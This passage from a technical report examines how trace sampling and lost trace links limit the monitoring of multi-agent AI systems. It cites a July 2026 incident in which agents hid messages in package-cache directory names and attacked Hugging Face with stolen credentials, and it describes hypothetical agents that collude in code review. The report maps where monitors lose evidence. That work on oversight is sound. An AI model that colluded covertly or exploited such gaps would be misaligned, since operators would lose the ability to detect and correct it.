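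Sampling whole flows did much better, finding 21, 18 and 13 of the jumps, but the comparison overstates its advantage. The researchers matched the methods by the number of flows that appeared in the sample, even if only one packet of a flow was left. As a result, flow sampling kept about 37%, 8% and 1.5% of the traffic, while packet sampling kept 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The gap is smaller at similar volumes. Flow sampling found 18 jumps with about 8% of the traffic, and packet sampling found 19 with 10%. Flow sampling still looks better at the low end, where it found 13 jumps with 1.5% of the traffic and packet sampling found six with 1%.

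These results are worse than the formula for large groups would suggest. A jump in traffic consists of a great many connections, and even a thin sample is almost certain to include some of them. But no single connection gives the jump away, because the detector has to see that there are unusually many. Mai and colleagues show why this gets harder. If the number of new connections per second has mean λ and variance σ², then after sampling flows at rate p its variance is approximately

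p²σ² + p(1 − p)λ

The p²σ² term is the real variation, and p(1 − p)λ is noise from sampling. Sampling 1% of the data instead of all of it divides the real variation by 10,000, while the noise at 1% is about a hundredth of λ. At a sampling rate of one in 1,000, noise made up almost 80% of the total variance in their data. An operator who hopes to detect collusion from a rise in some count, such as the number of files agents share, would face the same difficulty.

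Port scans are closer to the case where any few of many traces are enough for detection. A scanner tries many addresses or ports to see which respond, and most attempts consist of one packet. *Impact of Packet Sampling on Portscan Detection* (Mai, Sridharan and colleagues, 2006) used an hour of traffic with 447 scanners that earlier researchers had identified with several detectors and checked by hand. The detector in the table below counts connection attempts that seem to have failed, and needs about six observations to classify a source.

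| Packets kept | Scanners found, of 447 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All | 356 (80%) | 323 |
| 1 in 10 | 367 (82%) | 995 |
| 1 in 100 | 309 (69%) | 219 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 136 (30%) | 16 |

The decline at low rates matches the theory. If a scanner makes 1,000 attempts, a 1% sample contains about ten of them and has a 93% chance of containing at least six. A 0.1% sample contains about one and has only about a 1 in 1,700 chance of containing six or more. The 136 scanners that the detector still found were presumably the ones that made the most attempts.

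The formulas don't account for the false alarms at a sampling rate of one in 10. An ordinary connection opens with a packet that asks the other side to respond. If the sample keeps that packet and drops the rest, the connection looks like a failed attempt, and a computer with several such connections looks like a scanner. Sampling thus tripled the number of innocent computers under suspicion. On a recording from a mobile network, false alarms rose from 20 to 167. Something similar could happen with agents if software dropped individual spans. A span in which an agent opens a file of credentials looks like theft if the span with the user's request for the file is missing.

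Mai and colleagues made false alarms very rare by using a detector that also checks whether the apparent failures are spread over many addresses, a pattern that sampling doesn't distort much. Its detection rate was almost the same as that of the detector they had adapted.

### Later tests

More recent experiments broadly agree. Alikhanov, Jang and colleagues used a public dataset with 13 types of attack to measure how many malicious flows leave no packet in the sample (*Investigating the Effect of Traffic Sampling on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, 2021). On average, sampling missed 20% of malicious flows at one packet in 10, 50% at one in 100 and 80% at one in 1,000. (The paper's conclusion gives 50% for one in 10, which contradicts its results.) The best detector they tried caught 98% of malicious flows in the full data and about 80% at one in 10, while its false-alarm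 rate rose from 0.01% to 0.5%.

The formula for single traces applies here, with m as the number of packets in a flow. If every flow had 15 packets, the formula would predict a loss of about 20% at one in 10, which matches the observed loss, 86% at one in 100 and over 98% at one in 1,000. The observed losses at the two lower rates were smaller because some attacks have very long flows, which are still detected under heavy sampling, while short ones are soon missed. The average loss can therefore look tolerable even when a whole class of attack is no longer detected. *Influence of Data-Reduction Techniques on Traffic Anomaly Detection*, which covers a week of traffic on two research networks, reports the same pattern. On one network, the less common types of anomaly made up over 30% of detections at one packet in 100 but only about 5% at one in 100,000. Outages and apparent denial-of-service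 attacks, which change the traffic most, were least affected by sampling.

*Malicious traffic detection on sampled network flow data with novelty-detection-based models* (Campazas-Vega, Crespo-Martínez and colleagues, 2023) argues that detectors can find malicious traffic even when only one packet in 1,000 is sampled. This is possible for an attack that sends many thousands of packets, which may explain why some researchers are more optimistic about sampling.

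*XNET* (2026) illustrates the difference between pᵏ and p. Papastergiou, Subramani and colleagues mixed recordings of 20 malware infections into ordinary university traffic. A standard intrusion detector raised 2,792 alerts on the full mixture, all from the malware. The researchers then cut the traffic by 75% in several ways, repeating each basic sampling method 1,000 times. Keeping random packets preserved 1.2% of the alerts, and keeping random whole flows preserved 21%.

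When a quarter of the traffic is left, an alert that needs one complete flow should still fire about 25% of the time, close to the 21% observed. An alert that needs three particular packets should fire 0.25³, or 1.6%, of the time, close to the 1.2% observed. Papastergiou and colleagues explain that many alerts depend on the detector having seen earlier packets of the same connection.

Their own system, XNET, preserved 99.6% of the alerts with the same cut in traffic. It keeps everything sent to or from addresses that few computers on the network have contacted, and samples popular destinations at about 1%. The test suited this rule because most of the malware used addresses that were new to the university. Ten of the 12 alerts it lost came from popular destinations. The agents in July 2026 met in a package repository that all of them had ordinary reasons to use, and a rule like XNET's would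 probably have classed it as popular.

Summarising the data before sampling it also loses less information. In *Where to Sample*, Amado, Pereira and colleagues (2024) had a network switch use every packet to update running statistics, such as counts and averages for each connection, and then pass only one in 1,024 of the resulting records to a detector. The detector did better than chance on 14 of 15 attack recordings, compared with three when it computed the same statistics from one packet in 1,024. With a different detector, 69 other attacks and a sampling rate of one in 4,096, summarising first did better than chance on 41 attacks, while sampling first did worse than chance on most.

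The switch can track only about 16,000 to 32,000 connections at once, depending on the detector, and its designers had to decide in advance which statistics to keep. An agent operator could likewise count the tool calls and messages in every run, which takes few resources, and store few full transcripts. In the billing case, those counts would have looked normal for both agents.

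## Deciding which traces to keep before, during or after the event

Random sampling loses rare cases because the software chooses traces without regard to what happened in them. If it waits to see how a request turns out, it can choose better, but the operator has to store the data somewhere in the meantime. Four policies handle this differently:

| Policy | When the software decides | What the decision can take into account | What happens to the other traces |
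|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling | When the request starts | The type of request | No program records them |
| Tail sampling | After the request seems to have finished | Everything in that one trace | A central server deletes them |
| Retroactive sampling | When a program detects a symptom | Anything a program can check on the spot | Each machine soon overwrites them |
| Outlines (Mint) | While the machines are recording | Unusual values and rare sequences of steps | The operator keeps an outline of each |

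### Head sampling

Head sampling rates are often very low. Jaeger, a widely used open-source tracing tool, keeps 0.1% of traces by default, according to its documentation. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that some production systems keep as few as 0.001%, or one trace in 100,000. If only one trace contains evidence of a problem, the chance of keeping that evidence equals the sampling rate.

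Most of the traces a random sample keeps are repetitive. In Train-Ticket, a test system that imitates a railway booking service, the most common 24.3% of execution paths account for 82.3% of all traces, according to *Gleaner* (2026). Jaeger can partly correct for this by setting a separate sampling rate for each type of operation, with higher rates for rarely used operations, so that each type yields a similar number of traces. This would not have helped with the billing program, because agents A and B used only common operations such as editing files and running tests.

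### Tail sampling

In *99.99% of Your Traces Are (Probably) Trash*, Cruz compares head and tail sampling on an imaginary online sale. Customers make 600,000 checkout requests, of which 9,000 fail and 1,500 are very slow. Head sampling at 1% stores 6,000 traces, including 90 of the failures and 15 of the slow requests. A tail-sampling rule that keeps every failure, every slow request and 1% of the rest stores 16,395 traces, of which 10,500 are failures or slow requests.

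But the programs have to record and send all 600,000 traces to get this result, because a failure may appear only in the last span, when it is too late to record the earlier ones. Cruz also applies the tail rule after 1% head sampling, as an operator might do to save money. Only 164 traces remain, including the same 90 failures and 15 slow requests as before, since the tail rule can't recover traces the programs never recorded.

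The central server also has to decide when a trace is complete. OpenTelemetry gives an example configuration that waits 10 seconds, and Zhang and colleagues give the default as 30 seconds. Some agents work for hours, so with a 30-second wait the server would decide whether to keep such a run based only on its earliest activity. To judge the whole run, the operator would have to extend the wait to hours and hold all the data until then.

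Rules about more than one trace are harder still to apply. A large system needs many servers to process its traces, and OpenTelemetry requires all spans of a trace to reach the same server. Operators usually ensure this by assigning traces to servers by trace ID. Agent A's trace and agent B's trace have different IDs, so with ten servers they have a 90% chance of going to different ones. Neither server could then apply a rule such as "keep both traces if one agent opened a file that the other wrote". Even if both traces went to the same server, it would have kept or discarded Monday's trace long before Tuesday's began. Assigning traces by project would send both to the same server, but would split up any trace that involved two projects.

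### Retroactive sampling

Most of the cost of tail sampling comes from sending and processing traces. Writing them to a machine's own memory is cheap. Zhang and colleagues built a tracing system called Hindsight around this difference. It works like a dashboard camera that records all the time but saves the footage only after a collision:

1. Every program records every request in detail, but writes the data only to memory on its own machine.
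2. When a request moves to another machine, it carries a *breadcrumb*, the address of the machine it came from, which the new machine stores.
3. If a program detects a symptom, such as an error or an unusually long wait, it fires a *trigger* by passing the trace ID to the local collector, a helper program that manages the stored data.
4. The collector informs a central coordinator, which follows the breadcrumbs from machine to machine. In Zhang and colleagues' tests this took less than a tenth of a second, even under heavy load.
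5. Each machine on the path sets aside its part of the trace and sends it to central storage.
6. If no trigger fires, the machine eventually overwrites the data, starting with the trace it has gone longest without using.

A trace is *coherent* if it includes the records of every machine that handled the request. Engineers need coherent traces because the cause of a fault and its symptom are often on different machines. Hindsight's collectors therefore discard only whole traces. When several machines run out of capacity at once, they rank traces by a hash of the trace ID so that they all discard the same ones. This is a form of consistent sampling.

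To compare the policies, Zhang and colleagues built a test system of 93 services, modelled on production traces from Alibaba, and sent it up to 14,000 requests a second. They marked a random 1% of requests as edge cases and counted how many of these each policy captured as coherent traces.

| Policy | Edge cases captured | Loss of peak throughput | Highest network load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | About 1% | Negligible | 1.4 MB/s |
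| Tail sampling | About 100% at 1,000 requests/s, 71% at 2,000, 28% at 3,000 | 14% | 78 MB/s |
| Tail sampling in which programs wait for the server | At best 47 a second, at 6,000 requests/s | 42% | 72 MB/s |
| Hindsight | 99–100% at every load | Under 3.5% | 2.6 MB/s |

Tail sampling failed under load because the central server couldn't keep up and the programs began to drop spans indiscriminately. At peak load, 98.8% of the traces tail sampling captured were incoherent, and it captured fewer edge cases than head sampling did. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if adding servers scaled perfectly, tail sampling would need 100 times the server capacity of 1% head sampling.

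Hindsight's result depends on the generous assumption that important traces are recognised straight away. The test program itself fired the trigger for each edge case as soon as the request finished. The experiment therefore shows that Hindsight can collect almost any trace recognised that quickly, but not how often anyone would recognise one in time.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of trigger delay separately. With 10 megabytes of memory per machine, Hindsight captured nearly every trace if the trigger was immediate, 58% if it came half a second late and under 20% at 0.6 seconds. With 100 megabytes, it captured over 90% at delays of up to three seconds and under 20% by 6.4 seconds. The default of one gigabyte keeps data for about a minute. The operator can extend that time by adding memory or recording fewer requests, but the machine that fills up first sets the limit for the whole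 trace.

### Lateral traces

The request that shows a symptom may not be the one that caused it. A request might be slow because it was stuck in a queue behind another, so the engineer also needs *lateral traces*, the traces of other requests that interacted with the one being investigated. A Hindsight trigger can include several trace IDs, and Hindsight then collects all of those traces.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a distributed file system. They set a trigger to fire when a request waited unusually long in a queue and to collect the ten requests that had left the queue before it. They then sent a burst of ten resource-intensive requests. The trigger fired on an ordinary read request that had been waiting behind the first of these. In the end, Hindsight captured all ten resource-intensive requests, along with eight unrelated earlier requests and nine more ordinary reads.

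Of the four policies, this one comes closest to handling the billing case, in which the harm appeared in agent B's trace and part of the explanation was in agent A's. An operator could keep a list of the last ten runs that touched each shared folder, and collect all ten traces if one of the runs later looked suspicious. Such a list takes little space and could go back to Monday. But with a one-minute buffer, agent A's trace would have been gone for a day by the time the trigger fired, and the list would supply only its ID.

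A list of the last ten messages would also have been too short in July 2026. The agents posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours of their message board, so ten messages would have covered about 90 seconds on average.

### Keeping an outline of every trace

All the policies so far either keep a trace in full or discard it entirely. *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that at Alibaba, which combined head and tail sampling, the software had discarded an average of 27.17% of the traces that analysts looked up over 30 days. In one case, analysts needed requests from four days earlier, and nobody could have known at the time that those requests would matter.

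One large e-commerce system at Alibaba produces about 20 petabytes of traces a day, too much to store in full. But most of this data is repetitive. In one Alibaba service, 146,985 traces followed only eight patterns.

Mint, the system Huang and colleagues built, stores each pattern once. For example, it would split the span texts "fetch the totals for invoice 1041" and "fetch the totals for invoice 2093" into a shared pattern, "fetch the totals for invoice <*>", and the parameters 1041 and 2093. It groups numerical values into broad ranges, so 20 becomes "between 9 and 27". It also stores trace structure this way, keeping one copy of each distinct tree of spans on a machine.

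Mint also records which traces followed which pattern, using a Bloom filter, a very compact table that can test whether an ID belongs to a set. The filter sometimes wrongly reports that an ID is in the set (Huang and colleagues set the rate at 1%), but it never misses one that is. Mint sends the patterns and filters for every trace to central storage. It holds each trace's parameters in a small local buffer and sends them only if the trace has an unusual value, contains a word on a list of warning signs or follows a rare path. Anyone who looks up any other trace gets an outline that shows the steps in order with the details masked.

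In tests on two open-source systems, with 5% of requests marked as abnormal, Mint cut storage to an average of 2.7% of what full tracing needs and network load to 4.2%. Both figures are lower than head sampling at 5% would produce, because Mint also compresses the traces it keeps in full. In a 14-day trial at Alibaba, it returned at least an outline for every trace users looked up.

The outlines also helped software find the causes of faults. Huang and colleagues injected 56 faults and ran three diagnosis programs on the traces that each policy had kept. The programs' first guess was right 50–70% of the time with Mint's traces, depending on the program and the test system, and less than 38% of the time with traces from head, tail or retroactive sampling. The programs compare faulty traces with normal ones, and the other policies had thrown away most of the normal ones. A monitor that looks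 for unusual contact between agents would need a similar record of usual contact.

But agents' text is much less repetitive than database queries. By default, Mint groups two pieces of text under one pattern only if they share at least 80% of their words in the same order, which few messages between agents would. An operator would have to either store most messages in full, which would use up the savings, or mask them. Masking would probably have been a serious mistake in July 2026, because the agents wrote to each other by creating directories in a package cache and using each directory's name as the text of a message, as Wijk and colleagues explain. An outline might have shown over a thousand agents creating directories, which is odd, but it would have omitted what they wrote.

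### What partial traces can estimate

Samples and fragments are still useful for counting. If software keeps 5% of traces at random, each one represents 20. Ertl's *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* extends this to traces in which each program has its own sampling rate. In the earlier example, the planner sampled at 50% and the operator got complete records of 5% of traces. The simplest method uses only these complete traces and counts each one 20 times. To count the planner's runs alone, an analyst can count every planner span twice, which is more precise because it uses data from ten times as many traces. Ertl gives a general method that uses fragments and doesn't require knowing whether a trace is complete.

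These estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many repetitions. That is good enough for common events. If agents open a shared file 10,000 times in separate traces, a 1% sample gives an estimate that is typically off by about 10%. But if three acts of collusion occur in separate traces, the estimate will still average three, yet it will be zero 97% of the time and at least 100 otherwise.

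The method also requires the operator to know the rate at which the software kept each trace. An analyst can't treat a trace kept because it triggered an alarm as one of a random 1%, and tracing software usually discards the reason after deciding to keep a trace, according to *Enabling Multi-Dimensional Distributed Trace Comparison with Contrast* (2026). Every rate must also be above zero. Jaeger's example configuration sets the rate to zero for routine health checks, which makes sense for finding slow pages, but no estimate could then include anything agents did through those operations.

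### Whether collusion would set off a trigger

Retroactive sampling did best in the 93-service experiment, so it is the natural candidate for an operator that can't keep every trace. Zhang and colleagues designed it for problems whose symptoms a program can detect on a single machine soon after the cause. Some harmful coordination fits that description. Suppose one agent leaves a password in a shared folder, and ten seconds later another agent uses it to log in to a server unrelated to its task. The server can check the login against a list of permitted accounts, without records from any other machine, and fire a trigger at once. If the trigger also lists the last few runs that used the folder, Hindsight would collect both agents' traces.

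At the other extreme, suppose two agents review each other's code. Over a week of polite, ordinary comments, they settle into approving each other's changes without checking them. Each comment is harmless on its own, so a program monitoring a single machine would find no symptom, such as a forbidden word or failed login. By the end of the week, a short buffer would no longer hold the first comments. Rose and Abdelnabi (2026) argue more generally, in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, that finding colluders in an unknown subgroup requires an inference from several agents together. A trigger that watches one agent at a time can't make that inference.

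The July 2026 incident was somewhere in between. The agents' attack on Hugging Face involved stolen credentials, which a program could have detected. But by then the agents had been in contact on the board for more than two days. A trigger set off by the attack, with a one-minute buffer, would have saved records of the break-in but lost most records of the planning.

An operator would therefore want triggers that fire earlier, on signs of coordination rather than on the harm. Idowu and colleagues suggest monitoring messages, changes to shared data, the contents of tool calls and what agents write to memory, as well as results that are suspiciously stable. Several such signals are cheap to check:

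| Signal | When it would probably have fired in July 2026 | Harmless activity that also sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| An agent writes to shared storage outside its own task | With the first message on the board | Saving temporary files or updating a cache |
| An agent reads something written by an agent on a separate task | When a second agent found the board | Using shared code or documentation |
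| An agent contacts an outside service that its task doesn't require | By the attack on 11 July | Looking up an error message |
| Agents' results are unusually similar | Perhaps never | Agents built on the same model doing similar work |

The second signal suits agents that should have no contact at all, such as those in the ExploitGym tests. An operator could use it without guessing which prefix the agents would put on their messages, but would still have to anticipate that agents might write to the package cache. The same signal would fire constantly in an office where agents share a codebase.

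*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) includes different kinds of innocent lookalikes in its test set for monitors, such as agents that coordinate honestly in a private channel and agents that are told to collude but refuse. A trigger on private contact would fire for the honest coordinators as well as for real colluders.

A trigger that only decides which traces to keep can tolerate many more false alarms than one used to accuse an agent or stop its work. If 300 of an operator's 1,000 daily runs write to shared storage, keeping only the traces of those runs would cut the number stored by 70%, even if all 300 were harmless. A monitor could then examine the 300 more closely. *GroupGuard* (2026) uses a similar sequence for collusive attacks. Its first layer continuously checks for anomalies in how agents support and question one another, and its second layer sets traps to test their intentions.

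Zhang and colleagues also tested how a badly chosen trigger affects others. They ran one trigger that fired on half of all requests alongside two that fired on 0.1% and 1%, and limited how much data each machine could send. Hindsight still captured nearly all the traces for the two rare triggers because it gives each trigger its own share of capacity. It had to drop many of the noisy trigger's traces, and it used a hash of the trace ID to decide which ones. This is effectively random sampling, so the noisy trigger has the same poor odds of capturing rare cases.

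Software that learns which records to keep still needs someone to choose the signal it learns from. *An Online Probabilistic Distributed Tracing System* (Toslali, Qasim and colleagues, 2024) describes Astraea, which gradually samples spans less often if they don't help explain why some requests are slower than others. It located 92% of the slowdowns the researchers injected while using 25% of the available instrumentation. Leaving a note in a folder takes a few milliseconds, and that time hardly varies, so software trained this way would learn to record it less and less.

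### What a missed trigger costs

Someone can reread a stored trace if a monitor overlooks something in it, but the evidence is lost if a trigger fails to fire before the buffer expires. The chance of keeping the evidence is therefore no higher than the chance that the trigger fires in time, however much detail the machines recorded.

Triggers also have to be set before anyone knows what to look for. The message board did not exist when OpenAI's runs began on 7 July, but OpenAI could later search for its address and find 1,196 relevant transcripts because it had kept them. Alibaba had a milder version of the same problem. Its engineers knew their system well and were dealing with ordinary faults, yet their sampling rules had not kept the traces sought in more than a quarter of lookups. Rules for detecting a kind of collusion nobody has seen before would presumably do worse.

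People may not recognise warning signs even when they appear in time. OpenAI's security tools flagged suspicious agent activity on 27 June, and the company later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If an alert automatically preserves the traces of every agent involved, investigators can still return to them after someone has wrongly dismissed the alert.

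The incident also suggests how long a buffer would need to last. On 20 July, nearly 12 days after the first message on the main board, OpenAI first found evidence that its own agents might be responsible. At Hindsight's default rate of about a gigabyte a minute, each machine would need some 17 terabytes to store that many days of data. Agents produce less data than a busy web service, so they may need much less space. If an agent's run generated ten megabytes of text an hour, one gigabyte would hold 100 hours of its work, and an ordinary disk could hold months. For many agent systems, a buffer of several weeks may therefore be more practical than a perfect set of triggers.

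## Links between agents lost by accident

An operator that stores every record for weeks may still be unable to tell which request led to which action. This can happen after a *propagation break*, a handoff at which the work continues without its trace context. Unlike a command the software never recorded, an agent's command after a propagation break is on record with its time and result. But it is in a separate trace from the request that led to it, and nothing in either trace links it to the other.

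### A task on a queue

Suppose the billing company has to send corrected invoices to 40 customers, and its software puts the job on a queue:

1. The program that handles the request is working under trace T1. It writes a task to the queue with the customer numbers and the month. The task format has no field for a trace ID.
2. Ten minutes later, a worker program takes the task. It has everything it needs to do the job, but no trace ID.
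3. The worker calls the email service. Its tracing library looks for a current trace, finds none and starts a new one, T2.
4. The email service sends the invoices and reports success.

T1 now ends at the queue, and T2 begins with an email job that no request seems to have caused. The company's tests all pass because they check only whether customers get their invoices. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the call that starts T2 as "root-like" because it looks like the root of a new request.

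Copying the trace context at every handoff would cause other errors. If the worker combines tasks from five requests into one batch of emails, the batch has no single parent. A delayed retry belongs to the original request but shouldn't inherit a deadline that has already passed. A nightly clean-up job belongs to no request, but a worker that keeps the context of its previous task would attach the job to that task's request.

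### How common breaks are on one large platform

Dang and colleagues at TikTok and Douyin Vision studied the thousands of small services behind a large short-video platform. In a snapshot from July 2025, 673 of 1,133 services (59%) had at least one break. A service with one broken call among hundreds counts the same as one that breaks every call, so 59% is not the share of links lost.

The engineers also inspected 1,088 root-like calls from 73 services to find out what had caused them:

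| Finding | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| No user request caused the call, or developers had detached it on purpose | 53.3% |
| Mismatched lifetimes or configuration | 20.2% |
| Propagation break | 15.6% |
| The caller was a helper program with no identity of its own | 10.8% |

Only about one in six calls that looked like the start of a trace had actually lost its link to an earlier call, so a trace with no visible origin is weak evidence that anything went wrong.

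Finding the faulty handoff is slow. Dang and colleagues examined 123 broken calls and found that 91% had at least five layers of services upstream. That depth suggests how many places an engineer might have to search, though it doesn't measure the distance to the fault. In 20 cases repaired by hand, the median repair took 90 minutes, not counting review and release.

Backstitch, the system they built, automates most of this work. It runs a service in a test environment, first idle and then with a replay of real requests. If a root-like call appears only during the replay, a request probably caused it. An AI coding agent then traces the source code back from that call to the last point that still had the context, and changes the handoff there. Backstitch repeats the replay to check the repair, and engineers review the change before release.

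The share of call types with a break fell from 20.12% to 8.55% over the 112 days to August 2026. A call type is one service calling one method of another. These figures exclude known exceptions such as scheduled jobs; with those included, the rate fell from 32.52% to 19.82%. The exceptions accounted for about 12 percentage points at the start and 11 at the end, so the improvement didn't come from relabelling more breaks as exceptions. But the study had no comparison group of unrepaired services, and other changes to the software may have contributed.

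In a closer look at 240 repaired calls, the rate fell from 90.46% to 4.69%. The engineers chose these calls from repairs already confirmed as successful in production records, so a large fall was almost guaranteed. The timing of the fall is more informative. The rate was 79.92% the day before each service released its repair, 16.46% on the day of release and 8.02% the day after.

Repairs also revealed other breaks, so an operator's first count of its breaks will probably be too low. Among the services behind the platform's main video feed, 586 had a newly observed break in the first round and 637 in the second, partly because restored links made calls further down the chain visible. By the sixth round the number had dropped to 37.

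### How breaks add up along a chain

Suppose a task passes through five handoffs, and each has an independent 80% chance of keeping its link, roughly matching a 20% break rate. The whole chain then stays linked with probability 0.80⁵, or about 33%. If each handoff has a 91.5% chance of keeping its link, as at the end of the study, the probability rises to about 64%.

That breaks occur independently is an assumption, not a finding of the study. If all the breaks came from one faulty queue library that a fifth of chains used, 80% of chains would survive whole. The break rate also counts a rarely used call type as much as a busy one. The traffic-weighted rate fell from 6.90% to 1.87%, which would raise a five-step chain's chance of surviving from 70% to 91%. The weighted rates are lower than the unweighted ones because rarely used calls broke more often than busy ones. If agent systems are similar,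 unusual contact between agents is more likely than routine contact to go unlinked.

Breaks also undo the main advantage of head sampling, which is that it keeps or drops a trace whole. After a break, the rest of the work has a new trace ID, so the software makes a new and independent decision about whether to keep it. At a sampling rate of p, a chain with one break survives complete with probability p², as if the two parts had never belonged together. For a five-handoff chain with a 20% chance of a break at each handoff, the probability of keeping every part is

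p × (0.8 + 0.2p)⁵

With 10% sampling, this is 3.7%, compared with 10% if no links were lost. Even then, the reader usually gets separate fragments and has to work out that they belong together.

### Tool calls through MCP

Agents often call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July 2026, reserves a place for trace context in a request's `_meta` field. If an agent calls a tool to test the billing program, the request might contain:

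```json
"params": {
  "name": "run_tests",
  "arguments": { "suite": "billing" },
  "_meta": {
    "traceparent": "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
  }
}
```

A server must reject a request that lacks the protocol version or the client's capabilities. But trace context is optional, so a request without a `traceparent` is valid. Any `traceparent` the client includes must follow W3C's format.

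The official proposal behind this rule documented what some software was already doing and included a warning that traces would break if developers gave the field different names, according to the Model Context Protocol project. Cole made the same point in a proposal for the related Agent Client Protocol, giving the example of one program writing `traceparent` while the other expects `otel.traceparent`. The link would be lost even though both programs handled trace context as their developers intended.

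Even when programs agree on a field's name, the receiving program may not use the value. The official MCP toolkit for Ruby passes the trace fields through unchanged but leaves it to the developer to connect them to tracing software, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*. According to the documentation for Langfuse, a tracing tool for AI applications, MCP clients and servers produce separate traces by default. This can be useful if different teams manage the client and server, but anyone following an agent's work then has to join the traces.

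### Messages between agents

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for agents to delegate tasks to each other, including agents built by different companies. Version 1.0.0 of A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines two standard request parameters, one for the protocol version and one for extensions, and neither identifies a trace. A2A Protocol's separate guidance, *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, recommends that clients and servers pass W3C trace context in web headers, but an agent that ignores this recommendation still complies with A2A.

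AG2's *Tracing Remote Agents* explains that the agent framework passes trace headers across A2A calls, so engineers don't have to match each service's logs by hand. For A2A's Java software, *OpenTelemetry Integration for A2A* describes a separate module that carries trace context into work that continues in the background. *A2A Extensions* (Google's Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes an optional extension that lets an agent return a log of the tools and agents it called. If an agent it calls also supports the extension, that agent's log can appear inside its own. In a chain of five agents, if one in the middle lacks the extension, the first agent could therefore get no log of what happened further down.

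A program that sits between two agents can also break a trace. syn-zhu's *fix* (2026), a proposed change to the agent platform kagent, reports that the platform's controller dropped web headers, including `traceparent`, when it forwarded requests. The agents on either side of the controller could both have followed the guidance and still ended up in separate traces.

Long tasks have the same problem as the queue. In one of the A2A specification's examples, a user asks an agent for a quarterly sales report, and the agent sends a notification when it finishes. The notification is a new web request, and in the example it has a task ID but no trace context. To continue the original trace, the agent's software would have to store the context with the task and restore it when it sends the notification.

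Nobody seems to have published a break rate for multi-agent systems comparable to the one from Dang and colleagues. Published designs differ in how they link agents' records. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents, each with its own log, so following a request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. Its developers suggest passing trace context over A2A to make this easier. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that puts the trace context in the message and records one span when an agent sends the message and a second when the next agent receives it.

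An operator could measure how often its own system loses links by sending marked test tasks over every known route between its agents and checking which ones arrive in the same trace. Dang and colleagues tested some services in a similar way, by adding a header to incoming requests and checking whether it reached the outgoing calls. This method misses any routes the operator doesn't know about.

### Files, memory and plain text

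| Handoff | Where the trace context can go | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| MCP tool call | `_meta` field | The client omits it or the server ignores it |
| A2A message | Web header | A program in between drops it |
| A2A notification | Header of a new web request | The agent's software didn't store it with the task |
| Shared file | No standard place | The next agent gets only the contents |
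| Shared memory | A field in each entry, if the developer adds one | Software merges or rewrites entries |
| Text in a prompt | No standard place | An agent summarises text from several sources |

The last three handoffs are harder to trace because it is often unclear what the right link would be. If the planner leaves instructions in a file for the implementer, both are working on the same request, and losing the context is an ordinary propagation break. If an agent working on an unrelated request opens the file a week later, the planner's span should not be the parent of that agent's trace, but the planner still influenced its work. The record should then link the two traces with a reference, which OpenTelemetry calls a "span link". Creating one requires knowing who wrote the file.

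Summaries have the same problem as batches of emails. Suppose an agent reads 30 messages from six other agents, writes a one-page summary to shared memory and deletes the originals from its working notes. A second agent then acts on a one-sentence suggestion in the summary. Linking that action to all six agents who wrote the messages would be accurate but would hardly narrow the search, while linking it only to the summariser would hide who first made the suggestion.

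### Rebuilding links afterwards

When the context is gone, investigators can try to infer links from other information in the records.

An A2A task ID is a good link between an agent that delegates a task and the agent that performs it, but each receiving agent creates its own task IDs. If the planner delegates to the implementer, which delegates to a tester, the two tasks have different IDs, and an investigator needs a record from the implementer to connect them. The A2A specification recommends that clients list related tasks in their messages but doesn't require it.

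MCP's request IDs are less reliable for this purpose. A sender may reuse an ID after it has received the response, so the same ID can refer to many requests in a week of logs. If a connection fails before the response arrives, the client must send the request again under a new ID, so one intended action can appear as two (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2026). A shared connection doesn't show that requests are related either, because clients may mix unrelated requests on it.

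Timing can help recover a lost link, because a worker's call must come after the handoff that caused it, usually by a typical delay. Dang and colleagues cite several systems that use such clues, including TraceWeaver, which infers whole request trees from spans and their timing. *CrossTrace* (2025) addresses the similar problem of matching spans across threads and services. Even a method that gets most single links right can often get long chains wrong. If it gets 90% of links right and its errors are independent, it reconstructs a five-link chain correctly 59% of the time.

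Timing works best when little else is happening. If unrelated tasks enter a queue at random about once a minute, a 12-second window contains no competing task about 82% of the time. The July 2026 message board was far busier, averaging a new message or file every six seconds. The investigators' median timing error was 12 seconds, and a window extending that far on either side of an action would have contained about four messages or files, so timing alone could rarely have identified the author.

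**Content.** Searching the transcripts worked much better, and led the investigators to the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages. This is one of the few measured results for relinking agents' records. The success rate was high partly because the transcripts contained the commands that agents used to post. Searching by content helps less if an agent rephrases what it read. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* can store a hash of a tool call's arguments. A reader could then match identical arguments across traces without needing their text, but a one-character difference would prevent a match.

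*ExecWeave* (2026) points out that operating system records can add evidence, since they can show an effect even when no trace context reached it.

Inferring a lost link afterwards cannot repair the original run. Dang and colleagues note that the lost context may also have contained a deadline, an identity or a priority that should have governed the work while it was running.

### When a wrong link is worse than none

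A few wrong links matter much more in a search for rare coordination than in working out which service is slow on average. Suppose investigators have 10,000 pairs of traces that might be connected, and 20 of them are. If their method finds 90% of the real links and wrongly links 1% of the other pairs, it reports 18 real links and about 100 false ones, so only about 15% of the reported links are real.

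A wrong link can also stop a search too early. A trace with no parent shows that something may be missing, but if software attaches it to the wrong request, the gap is no longer visible, and an investigator may blame the wrong agent without looking for the real source. Operators should therefore store each inferred link with its evidence, separately from the recorded links, so that an investigator can discard a guess without damaging the original trace.

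### Accidental breaks as cover

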